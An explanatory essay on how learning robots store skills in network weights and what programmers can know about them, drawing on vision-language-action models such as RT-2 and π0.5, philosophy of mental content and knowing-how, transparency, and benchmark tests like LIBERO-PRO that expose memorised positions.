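# Can Programmers Know What a Learning Robot Has Learned?

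## What does a learned robot know, and where is it stored?

A learning robot gets some or all of its skills from training on data, whereas a conventional robot follows instructions that a programmer wrote for each movement. A robot's policy is the function that turns what it senses, together with any instruction, into movements. In a learning robot, the policy is usually a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs come close to the movements in its training data. The finished robot may know, in a loose sense, how high to grip a mug and which cupboard the mug belongs in, although nobody wrote either fact down.

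The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The research group Epoch AI notes that the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripted routines or are controlled remotely by a person. Programmers can easily find out what a scripted robot knows by reading its script.

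### From a line of code to a set of weights

Suppose a scripted arm has to grip mugs 10 centimetres above the table and bowls 4 centimetres above it. The program contains a line for each, something like `if object == "mug": grasp_height = 10`. A programmer can find the mug line, change the 10 to a 12, and be sure that nothing has changed for bowls.

A learned arm gets the same behaviour from demonstrations, which are recordings of the task, usually made while a person steers the robot. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that somebody steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, engineers train a model on the recordings, and the robot can then do the task. Each recording pairs the camera and joint-sensor readings at each moment with the person's next movement.

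A network small enough to work through by hand shows what training does with such pairs. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, w₁ and w₂, and it outputs the grasp height w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A mug is encoded as (1, 1) and a bowl as (1, −1), and both weights start at zero. In the first demonstration, a person grips a mug at height 10. The network outputs 0, so the error is 10. The training rule adds to each weight half the error times that weight's input, which makes the weights (5, 5). In the second demonstration, the person grips a bowl at height 4. The network outputs 5 − 5 = 0, so the error is 4, and the rule adds 2 to the first weight and subtracts 2 from the second. The weights are now (7, 3), which give the correct height for both the mug (7 + 3 = 10) and the bowl (7 − 3 = 4).

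Neither 10 nor 4 appears in this network, and each weight contributes to both heights. If a programmer raises the first weight from 7 to 9 so that the robot grips mugs at 12, the height for bowls also rises, from 4 to 6. To change only the height for mugs, the programmer has to change both weights, to (8, 4).

Real networks stack many such calculations in layers. According to the newsletter Construction Physics, a basic layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, adds more adjustable numbers called biases, and passes the results through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer takes the function's outputs as its inputs. Training compares the final output with the correct one and slightly adjusts the weights and biases throughout the network to reduce the difference.

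The numbers that the layers compute are the network's activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every new camera image. In the small network above, 7 and 3 are weights, and the 10 that comes out when a mug is in view is an activation. The difference matters to anyone inspecting a robot because the two hold different kinds of knowledge. The robot's lasting knowledge that mugs need a high grip is in its weights. Its knowledge that a mug is on the left of the table right now can only be in its activations, and it disappears from them when someone takes the mug away.

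A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy, and roboticists commonly judge a policy by the share of its rollouts that succeed. If too many fail, they can fine-tune the policy, which means training the existing network further on a smaller set of data for that task or robot.

### Records and weights

The scripted arm and the learned arm both store associations between situations and responses, but in very different forms.

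In the scripted arm, each association is a separate record. The same is true of a table with one row for mugs and another for bowls, and of the knowledge bases that engineers build by hand. The program reads only the row it needs. People can count the rows, note who added each one and when, and delete one without changing the others. But a table provides no answer for an object that nobody entered.

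The learned arm spreads its associations over its weights, which helps it handle objects that were not in its training. For example, when the small network receives the inputs (1, 0), which represent an object halfway between a mug and a bowl, it outputs 7. No demonstration contained a grip at 7 centimetres, but it is a sensible guess for such an object. A household robot constantly depends on guesses like this because kitchens keep changing.

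The same property makes the contents of a network hard to list. A table has a last row. A network gives some output for every possible input, so a complete list of its associations would have to run through every image that the cameras could deliver. Many of those associations have no date of entry and no author, since they follow from the weights without anyone having demonstrated them. (Weights can also hold something close to a copy of particular demonstrations; how often that happens in robots is a matter for experiment.)

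### One command through a vision-language-action model

The leading design for learned robots is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions. One widely used example is π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. It is no longer the company's most advanced model, but its weights are open, so outsiders can download and examine it. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model controls a wheeled robot with two arms and four cameras in homes that were not in its training data.

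Suppose someone tells this robot to put the dishes in the sink. The camera images, the words of the command and the robot's current joint positions become lists of numbers and enter the backbone, the large part of the network that began as a model trained on web data. The backbone is a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots. Each layer updates the numbers for each image patch or word using the numbers for the others, so the activations for the word "dishes" and for the part of the image showing a plate can influence each other.

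The first thing to come out is a short piece of text that names the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate". Only then does the model compute movements. Black and colleagues write the two steps as a product of probabilities. With o for what the robot senses, c for the command, s for the subtask and a for the block of movements, it reads

p(a, s | o, c) = p(s | o, c) × p(a | o, s).

The last term does not include the command c, so the person's request reaches the arms only through the subtask text, which anyone can read. But the text doesn't specify how high to grip the plate or from which side to approach it.

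Those details come from the action expert, a smaller network with its own weights that runs alongside the backbone. It uses the backbone's activations at every layer. To train it, engineers mix a demonstrated block of movements a with random noise ω to get τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ lies between 0 and 1, and have the expert predict the difference ω − a. When the robot is operating, the expert starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the predicted difference in each of ten steps, which leaves a short block of movements.

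Each instant in that block consists of 18 or 19 numbers, depending on the robot: targets for the two arms and grippers, the height of the torso and the speed of the wheels. The robot receives fifty such sets of targets a second, and simple controllers drive the motors towards them without further planning or collision checks. Then new images arrive and the cycle repeats, with the subtask text updated less often than the movements. When the model outputs joint angles, it does not output the height of the grip, which depends on the combined angles of one arm's joints.

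Both networks hold information about how to move, so the division between them does not separate facts from movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence model with a backbone of 4 billion weights and an action expert of 860 million. During training, corrections from the action expert do not pass back into the backbone. The backbone instead learns about movement by predicting movements in a compressed code of its own.

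### When knowledge enters

A robot of this kind acquires what it knows in several rounds, and each round overwrites or extends the same weights.

The network's knowledge begins with web pretraining, before any robot is involved. The network learns from images and text what plates, sinks and drying racks look like and what people say about them, and this data supplies knowledge that no demonstration contains.

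The next stage is robot pretraining, which took 280,000 training steps for π0.5. The data most relevant to its eventual job were about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores in around 100 homes. The other 97.6% of the training examples came from robot arms fixed to tables in other homes, many kinds of robot in laboratories, and web images with captions, questions and labelled objects. People also divided the longer recordings into subtasks and described each in words.

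Fine-tuning then fits the model to its purpose. Black and colleagues trained theirs for another 80,000 steps on data from mobile robots and home environments, keeping only successful recordings below a certain length. At this stage they added the action expert, whose weights started out random. They also added language demonstrations, in which an experienced user directed the robot through a chore by choosing one subtask command after another. Other groups fine-tune models for new machines. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one of its VLAs can adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data.

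A robot can keep learning after deployment, though usually not while it is moving. Engineers collect rollouts and train the model on them later. The training data for π0.7 include successful and failed rollouts from earlier models, labeled for speed, mistakes, and quality on a scale from 1 to 5. A person can also talk the robot through an unfamiliar task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and engineers can later fine-tune the model on that coaching so that it chooses the steps itself. Until they do, the coaching is stored as a recording and the model's weights stay the same.

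Because all these rounds act on the same weights, a single behaviour can have several origins. Black and colleagues retrained π0.5 without one source of data at a time to get a rough idea of what each contributed. When they left out the web data from these later rounds, the robot's performance on household chores in mock homes did not change by a statistically significant amount, but it became clearly worse at picking out named objects of kinds missing from its robot data. Leaving out the recordings from other types of robot made it worse at both. The comparison used ten trials per task for each version of the model, so it could show little beyond large effects. It also tested whole categories of data, so it does not show which recording taught the robot to hold a plate by its rim.

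### A picture of Taylor Swift

RT-2, the best-known example of using knowledge from the web to control a robot, predates π0.5. Google presented it in July 2023, and its researchers coined the term vision-language-action model to describe it. It had no action expert. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and had a web-trained network write the step numbers as if they were words. A typical output was a string of eight numbers: one for whether the task was over, three for the gripper's change of position, three for its rotation and one for how far to open it. The robot made that small movement, then the network received a new image and wrote the next string.

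To collect the robot data, workers spent 17 months steering 13 robots in office kitchens through more than 130,000 demonstrations of tasks such as picking things up and opening drawers (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). The researchers then put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, which it did. Karol Hausman, a member of the team, later pointed out that Swift had appeared nowhere in the robot data. The connection between her name and her face had to come from the web, and the movement from the demonstrations.

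The measured result of this test is modest. Brohan and colleagues tried each of the three celebrity instructions five times. The larger version of RT-2 succeeded in 8 of the 15 trials (53%), the smaller one in 33%, and two earlier models without RT-2's web-trained backbone in 20%. A robot that always delivered the can but chose among the three photographs at random would average 33%, and it would succeed in at least 8 of 15 trials about one time in eleven.

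The wider set of tests is much more convincing. On instructions such as moving a can to the number 3 or an apple to the cup of the same colour, the larger version of RT-2 averaged 60%, against 17% for RT-1, a predecessor trained on the same robot data. Most of this advantage seems to come from what RT-2 had learned before it ever controlled a robot, rather than from its being a far larger network than RT-1. When the researchers trained a 5-billion-weight version of RT-2 from scratch, without the web-trained weights, it performed very poorly.

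RT-2 could apply a demonstrated movement to a person or symbol that appeared only in its web data, but that data did not give it any new movements. A programmer who searched the robot recordings for Taylor Swift would have found nothing, even though the robot could respond to her name. RT-2 could not fold a towel or wipe with one, because nobody had demonstrated those movements. In a related tabletop experiment, it found the right pen but pushed it so that the pen rolled off the table.

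### Learned robots in late 2026

According to Lee, most robots to come out of the investment boom since 2023 run on models that share the basic design RT-2 introduced. Construction Physics names Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use VLAs. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports that humanoid robots running Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted car parts into trays with 96% success in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz. Skild AI, a start-up that builds one general model for many kinds of robot, announced in March that its software would run machines on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston, according to The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*.

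Homes are harder for robots. Market Business News reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials of chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. A version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. Reporters at November's Conference on Robot Learning, the field's main academic meeting, were unimpressed with the state of the art (ChinaTalk, *Robots Still Suck*).

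General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In tests earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that such models mostly failed when controlling the joints directly, but completed real tasks when supervising a separately trained controller. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, released in September, sets gripper positions directly and for a time led π0.5 on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra also stops for seconds at a time between movements, which is too slow for most practical work. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9% on the same benchmark, according to ChinaTalk. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's statement that the model's skill extends to robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on.

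These systems often store associations in both forms at once. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code, while a separate controller kept it upright. Before the scored attempts, each model had five practice runs per task to work out a strategy and save instructions for later. A programmer can read those instructions, but whatever led the model to write them is still in its weights.

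## What would it mean to know what a robot has learned?

Suppose a workshop wants a robot arm to clear drink cans off a bench. A person steers the arm through 200 demonstrations of picking up a can, carrying it to a wire basket and letting go. The can starts in a different place each time, but the basket always stands 60 centimetres to the right of the arm's base because nobody thought to move it. After training, the robot gets the can into the basket in 98 of 100 trials.

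One programmer watches these rollouts and concludes that the robot has learned to put the can in the basket. A colleague concludes that it has learned to release the can 60 centimetres to the right. Both descriptions fit every demonstration and every successful rollout. The programmers disagree only about what the robot would do in situations nobody has tried, such as with the basket 90 centimetres to the right. This case is invented, but an experiment would have to test situations like that one to find out whether a real policy follows objects or coordinates.

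### Why the demonstrations cannot decide

The task requires only one number, the distance r to the right at which the arm lets go. Suppose the network has two inputs, the basket's distance b as the cameras show it and a constant 1, so that r = w₁b + w₂. With the weights (1, 0), the robot lets go at whatever distance the cameras show for the basket, while with (0, 60) it always lets go at 60 centimetres. In training, b was always 60 and the person always let go at 60, so the demonstrations are reproduced without error by any weights with 60w₁ + w₂ = 60. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation, including (0.5, 30).

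Which pair of weights the robot ends up with depends on choices that nobody would call teaching, such as the unit of distance. The training rule from the mug-and-bowl network changes each weight in proportion to its input, so two weights that start at zero stay in the ratio b to 1. If the programmer measures in centimetres, this ratio is 60 to 1, and training in small steps settles near (0.9997, 0.017). If the programmer measures in metres, the ratio is 0.6 to 1, and training settles near (0.26, 0.44). The two robots had identical demonstrations and reproduce them equally well. But when someone moves the basket to 90 centimetres, the first robot follows it almost exactly, while the second lets go at about 68 centimetres and the can lands on the bench.

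A vision-language-action (VLA) model is pretrained on web data, so its backbone may already distinguish baskets from benches. That could make the basket easier to follow, but the demonstrations still don't determine whether the robot learns to follow it.

### Five things a programmer may want to know

"What has the robot learned?" can be a request for any of five kinds of knowledge.

| What the programmer wants to know | An answer in the case of the can |
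|---|---|
| What the robot can do | With the basket at 60 cm, it succeeds in 98 of 100 rollouts |
| What information it encodes | Its activations reveal where the basket is |
| What information it uses | Changing the encoded position changes where the robot lets go |
| Where the behaviour came from | The 200 demonstrations, earlier training, or both |
| What it will do in new cases | Where the can lands when the basket is at 90 cm, or missing |

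We can know what a robot can do and still know little about what information it has. A robot that always lets go at 60 centimetres can score 98 out of 100 without any information about the basket. Another robot might track the basket perfectly but score 40 because its gripper is slippery.

Information can also be present without affecting what the robot does. A backbone that learned to locate labelled objects in photographs may well encode the basket's position, so that someone could recover it from the activations, while the action expert sends the arm to the same point wherever the basket is.

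In this case the programmers know unusually well where the behaviour came from. They can replay all 200 recordings, but they still cannot tell which description is right. Conversely, tests could show that the robot follows baskets without showing whether it learned this from the demonstrations or from pictures on the web.

Programmers can know what information a robot uses without being able to fully predict what it will do. If they change the robot's encoded position for the basket by a few centimetres and the release point shifts with it, they have shown that the robot uses that position, but they still don't know what it will do with two baskets on the bench. They can also predict behaviour without examining the robot's activations. After trying the basket in a hundred places and recording where the can lands, they can make a good guess about where it will land when the basket is somewhere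 new.

Alan Turing (1950) expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, yet might still predict its behaviour to some extent. When he defined which machines could take part in his imitation game, he also allowed for ones whose builders had worked largely by experiment and so could not satisfactorily describe how the machines operated.

### Indeterminate content

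Since the 1980s, philosophers of mind have argued about a problem with the same structure: what makes an inner state about one thing and not about another that always accompanies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts Fred Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down to the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet held above the bacteria can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment but not if it is to indicate magnetic north, and the bacteria's history supports both readings.

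The can raises the same difficulty. If the robot lets go of it at 60 centimetres when the basket is at 90, the workshop will call that an error. But it is an error by the standard of what the robot learned only if the robot learned to use the basket. If it learned to let go at a point, it did so correctly. The engineers' intentions determine what the robot is supposed to do, but they cannot also determine what it learned, since the two may differ.

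Dretske suggested that a state is clearly about the distant thing only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. No finite list of cues, such as "magnetic north or dim light", could then replace the thing as what the state is about. Loewer objected that the list is finite after all, because learning ends at death. In a robot whose weights stay fixed after training, the list is complete when training ends.

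On Ruth Millikan's theory, the meaning of an inner state depends instead on what uses the state, and on what had to be true in the past for that use to succeed. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Snapping helped its ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so on this theory the frog's visual state means "frog food". For the robot, the answer depends on how it was trained. If engineers rewarded it each time a can landed in the basket, the basket explains why training kept the weights it did. If they trained it only to match the person's recorded movements, where the can landed played no part in the training procedure. If they selected only successful recordings, as Physical Intelligence did for π0.5, the basket affected training indirectly, by determining which recordings were used.

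Karen Neander gives more weight to causes. A frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected it to do so. On her account, the frog's state means something small, dark and moving. By this standard, a state in the robot can be about the basket only if the basket's position affects that state.

Jerry Fodor doubted that any such history could settle the matter. If flies and small dark moving things always occur together, he argued, a disposition to snap at one is as useful as a disposition to snap at the other. The usual reply is that selection is a causal process. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they exist because they pump. This reply works for hearts but helps less with the can, because both inputs to the small network drove its training and each affected the weights. Frogs pose a similar problem, since detecting small dark things and swallowing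 food both helped their ancestors survive. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* still treats indeterminacy as a prominent objection to such theories and proposes another solution.

### Moving the basket

The obvious experiment is to move the basket to 90 centimetres and watch.

If the can lands at the basket's old place, the robot does not always aim for the basket. It may still encode the basket's position. It may be using the edge of the bench as its guide, or it may adjust to the basket over short distances but aim for the old point when the scene looks too unfamiliar.

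If the can lands in the basket, the robot is not using a fixed release point. It could still be following the wire mesh, the dark round opening or the basket's shadow, which all moved with the basket. To test these, the programmers can replace the basket with a bucket or light the bench from the other side. Each test distinguishes between some of these possibilities but not others. If the can lands at 68 centimetres, as it did for the robot trained in metres, neither programmer's sentence was right, and the equation for r describes that robot better than any phrase about baskets.

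Pietroski devised a similar test for an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation lets them see red, which they enjoy, and every morning they climb a hill to look at red things. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in them means that the way is free of predators. Pietroski proposed planting a red flag among the predators. The kimu would walk up to it, which he took as evidence that the state means "red". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu and distinguishes the property that causes a state from the property it represents. Moving the basket likewise shows what controls the arm, but the result is compatible with different theories of what the arm's inner states represent.

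In the workshop, the remaining philosophical uncertainty about what a robot has learned is mostly harmless. The difference between "basket" and "dark round opening" matters in practice only if something else with a dark round opening, such as a coffee mug, may appear on the bench. Programmers need to distinguish between candidates that will apply to different objects where the robot works. Some properties always occur together. Fodor's example is having three sides and having three angles, and no robot that sorts triangles will ever fail because it learned one instead of the other.

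### Knowing how and knowing that

Both programmers put what the robot had learned into a sentence. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) gives a reason to doubt that skills take this form. He distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argued that knowing how cannot be reduced to knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his two best-known arguments.

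One argument is a regress. If acting intelligently always required first considering some truth about how to act, nobody would ever act, because considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly and so would require considering a further truth. The other argument is that learning facts, however many, is not enough to turn a bad player into a good one.

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that Ryle's regress arises only if using knowledge always requires a deliberate act of contemplation, and that it doesn't. Carl Ginet had already pointed out that a person who turns the knob and pushes to leave a room shows knowledge that this opens the door, without formulating the thought. On Stanley and Williamson's analysis, which *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to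 ride, and grasps this fact under a "practical mode of presentation". The second condition deals with the non-swimmer whose instructor points at a swimmer and says truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The non-swimmer now knows a fact about how to swim but still doesn't know how to swim.

Critics found the practical mode of presentation obscure. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a given system can execute. Anyone who represents a task in this way is thereby able to do it.

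A robot's weights nearly fit Pavese's description, though nobody wrote them as instructions. With its cameras, motors and software, the robot can carry out the calculation they specify. An engineer can copy the file to an identical arm, giving it the whole skill, without learning anything more about baskets and release points.

The programmer seems to be asking a different question from Ryle, who asked what a skilled person has. A programmer already has whatever the robot has, in the form of a file, and wants facts about it, such as what affects the release and where the skill fails. Knowing those facts is knowledge-that, even if the skill is not. The facts don't all have to be expressible in words. Levy and Fridland argue, against Stanley and Williamson, that skilled movement relies on motor representations that are not made of concepts, and there may be no good vocabulary for how an arm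 eases its grip in the last tenth of a second. A programmer can still plot the grip force, compare it across cans and point to the curve. So an observer can know a good deal about a skill that nobody can state in full. A short sentence such as "it puts the can in the basket" summarizes that knowledge, and can be wrong in the cases it leaves out.

### Successful prediction or the right inner state

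Both programmers also took it for granted that the robot has learned something definite. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a claim true.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, ties belief to prediction. People can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up or from what its designers built it to do. They can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, by treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his view, a system believes something if the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour from this stance includes that belief. People choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it predicts well is an objective fact. If two interpretations predict about equally well, and better than all others, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

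Dennett himself raises an obvious difficulty with this view, which is that a lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He excludes the lectern because saying it has beliefs and desires predicts nothing that people did not already know. By the same standard, if the arm always lets go at 60 centimetres, saying that it wants the can in the basket adds no correct predictions to those we can make from the distance alone.

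If the robot instead picked up a can it had dropped, went round a box that blocked its path, and followed the basket across the bench, one goal would predict many dissimilar movements. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett makes this the condition for ascribing goals to animals. The behaviour should form a class that no single mechanistic explanation covers. By this test, a hundred identical successes provide very little evidence that the robot's goal is "basket", because the evidence has to come from varied behaviour.

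Variety also narrows what the robot's states could be about. Dennett points out that someone could connect a thermostat's mechanism to a water tank, where it would regulate the water level just as well, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. Similarly, an arm with a fixed release point could drop bolts into a box without any change to its weights. An arm that finds baskets by sight, checks them by touch and responds to the words "the basket is behind you" would be much harder to repurpose.

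The opposing view treats a belief as an inner fact, much as having a virus is a fact about a patient whatever the symptoms are. In the version the philosopher Stephen Stich attributes to Dretske, some inner state first happens to indicate a feature of the world. Learning then links the state to a movement because the state indicates that feature. After that, the state has the function of indicating the feature and counts as a belief, or at least a forerunner of one.

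The two views can disagree about the same robot, such as the arm trained in centimetres, which follows a moved basket almost perfectly. On Dennett's view, the best interpretation is that it has information about where the basket is. On Dretske's view, the demonstrations cannot have given it a belief about the basket's changing position. The basket never moved during training, so the fact that an input tracks the basket cannot be why training linked that input to the release. The robot follows the basket by luck, because it happened to be trained in centimetres.

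Programmers have reason to care about both. Good predictions are enough to decide whether to let the arm run overnight. But predictions are based on cases someone has tried, and two robots can behave the same way in all of those for different reasons. One may calculate the release point from the basket's position, while the other stores a separate release point for each tested position. To tell them apart, programmers have to try a new position or examine how the robots work internally.

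Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that a language model's internal states should meet to count as representing beliefs. They look at internal states partly because a language model's behavior offers so little evidence. It is unclear whether language models have preferences, they cannot collect on a bet, and they have no bodies. This reason applies poorly to robots, which do have bodies. Their other reason, that researchers can read and change every number in the network, applies well to robots.

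Two of the conditions apply to the can almost directly. One, accuracy, requires that what researchers decode is usually right where the network ought to be right, so a decoded basket position should match the real one. The other, use, requires that the network rely on the information to produce its output. Accuracy alone is a weak test. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a language model represented sentences as true. The probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts. On sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. In the original sentences, truth had coincided with some other property, just as the basket had coincided with one spot on the bench.

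The remaining conditions, coherence and uniformity, need more adapting. Coherence requires consistent answers across logical combinations of sentences, but a policy that outputs only joint angles has no sentences to combine. A weaker form still applies, in which the position decoded from one camera's view should agree with the position decoded from another's. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so a probe that works for baskets should also work for buckets. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on pragmatic grounds, because it makes a representation useful to the people studying it, but a robot could clear the bench without it.

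They also discuss Harding's condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. A state that reads 60 when the basket is at 90 is wrong about the basket only if it normally varies with the basket's position. If it always reads 60, it carries no information about that position.

### Three kinds of transparency

A programmer who does look inside can be looking for different things. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

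Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. For the arm, that means knowing whether it follows the basket. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. If the arm throws a can on the floor one afternoon, the programmers want to know whether a camera froze, which they can't learn from the algorithm or the code.

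Having one kind does not guarantee having another, as Creel shows with examples from science. Telescopes on high-altitude balloons can record false data because cosmic rays flip bits in their electronics, and reading the program would not reveal this. Cosmologists long relied on two standard software packages without noticing errors in how the packages calculated integrals, until a team ran the same model in both and compared the results.

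A neural network involves two algorithms that are easy to confuse. Engineers wrote the one that does the learning and can explain it completely, but they may not understand the one the network has learned. In a small enough network, Creel notes, someone could trace every artificial neuron's response to a new image and predict the output, yet still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Likewise, a robotics company can log every activation in a failed rollout, and so know exactly what the network calculated, without knowing what rule the robot was following.

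Even complete access does not guarantee that an analysis will find the rule. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested popular neuroscience methods on a classic microprocessor, which engineers already understand at every level. They simulated it down to its transistors and had it run three video games. In one experiment, they removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing some transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* from starting but not the other two games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*, but they perform simple steps of arithmetic or logic that this game required and the others didn't.

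Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure in the data without explaining how the chip processes information. Similarly, if switching off part of a robot's network makes its arm miss the basket, that part is necessary for the behaviour under those conditions, but it may not be where the robot stores its knowledge of baskets. A microprocessor differs from a trained network in many ways, so the study cannot show that the same methods fail on robots. It is still a reason to try any new method first on a system whose workings people already know.

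### The argument that learned skills must stay opaque

Some philosophers hold that certain computational systems cannot be made transparent. Creel cites Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who consider one form of understanding impossible to achieve for some climate models. She also cites Paul Humphreys, who would give up insisting on transparency where opacity cannot be removed. A version for learning robots has four premises:

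1. A learned skill exists only in the network's weights, because nobody wrote it down.
2. No person can follow the calculation that the weights perform.
3. Anyone who cannot follow the calculation cannot know what the robot has learned.
4. No future method will change this.

The first premise is largely true. Some robots put part of what they are doing into words, as π0.5 does when it names its next subtask, but their movements come from the weights. Those weights need not be secret, and π0.5's are open. *Seeing without knowing* criticises treating the ability to see a system as the ability to know how it works, and π0.5 is a good example of the difference.

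The second premise is true of large models because of their size. The π0.7 model has about 4.9 billion weights, and reading one per second without sleeping would take a person about 154 years. Humphreys suggested that a calculation would become transparent in principle if people could slow it down enough to examine each step. Creel replies that checking the steps could take longer than a human lifetime, so the principle does not help in practice with such programs. The premise is not true of every learned skill, since anyone can follow the two-weight network above. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who deal with them, and the second premise is about the humans' situation.

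The third premise is the weak one. A programmer can find out that the arm follows the basket by moving the basket, and can find out which recordings were used in training by reading a list, without following the calculation in either case. Following the calculation would not be enough, either. A clerk with unlimited time could do every multiplication correctly and get the right joint angles without knowing that any of it concerned a basket. The premise is partly right, because tests cover only the cases people have tried, and a guarantee about every possible camera image would need some insight into the calculation as a whole.

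The fourth premise is a forecast about research, and nothing in the argument supports it. Humphreys later defined opacity relative to a particular person at a particular time, and on that definition it can diminish as methods improve. Creel accepts that some opacity may remain, but argues that one kind of transparency can be enough for a given purpose. If the workshop bolted the basket to the bench, the two programmers could leave their disagreement unresolved as long as the basket stayed bolted down.

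## How much can tests of behaviour reveal?

The simplest way to find out what a robot has learned is to change something in front of it and run it again. This works on any robot, including one whose maker keeps the weights secret. Roboticists do it on a large scale with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring.

The benchmark that developers of VLAs report most often is LIBERO, in which a simulated arm moves groceries, bowls and other household objects around a table. LIBERO includes 50 demonstrations for each of its 130 tasks. In the usual evaluation, a policy attempts 40 of these tasks 50 times each, and many recent policies succeed in more than 95% of attempts.

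Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that these scores mean less than they seem to, because the policies are tested on the same tasks they were trained on. The instruction, objects, scenery and goal are the same, and the starting positions differ too little to notice. A policy could therefore score well by going to the usual place, like an arm that always lets go of the can at 60 centimetres.

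### Swapping the objects

The extended benchmark LIBERO-PRO changes one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. In the position test, objects swap places.

The table shows average success rates over the 40 tasks. It includes two policies from November 2026. One is a small policy with 0.21 billion weights, described in *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026). The other is a general-purpose reasoning model trained to choose the gripper's next position, described in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). PatchWAM comes from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), and π0 is the predecessor of π0.5.

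| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Positions swapped | New task, same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 21% | 1% |
| PatchWAM | 98% | 9% | 5% |
| RageVLA | 96% | 59% | 52% |
| Tang and colleagues' model | 74% | 58% | 57% |

π0 and π0.5 still succeeded in more than 90% of rollouts when only the objects' appearance or the wording changed. But the demonstrated movement remains correct after those changes, so a policy can pass by repeating it.

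In individual rollouts, Zhou and colleagues took away the bottle of salad dressing the arm was supposed to pick up, and the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there, the arm picked up the soup. They attribute this to memorization. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later extension of the benchmark, describes similar failures but adds that these failures alone do not establish that memorization is the cause.

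Moving an object by measured distances reveals more. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 on ten tasks of putting groceries in a basket, with 200 rollouts at each distance. It succeeded in every rollout when nothing had moved, in about 91% when the target was 7 centimetres from its usual place, in 60% at 14 centimetres, in roughly 9% at 28 centimetres, and in none at 35 centimetres. A policy that always reached for one fixed point could not pick up an object 14 centimetres away, and one that reliably followed the object would not fail at 28. So π0.5 fits neither of the two programmers' descriptions. It may follow the object only over short distances, or only in some tasks.

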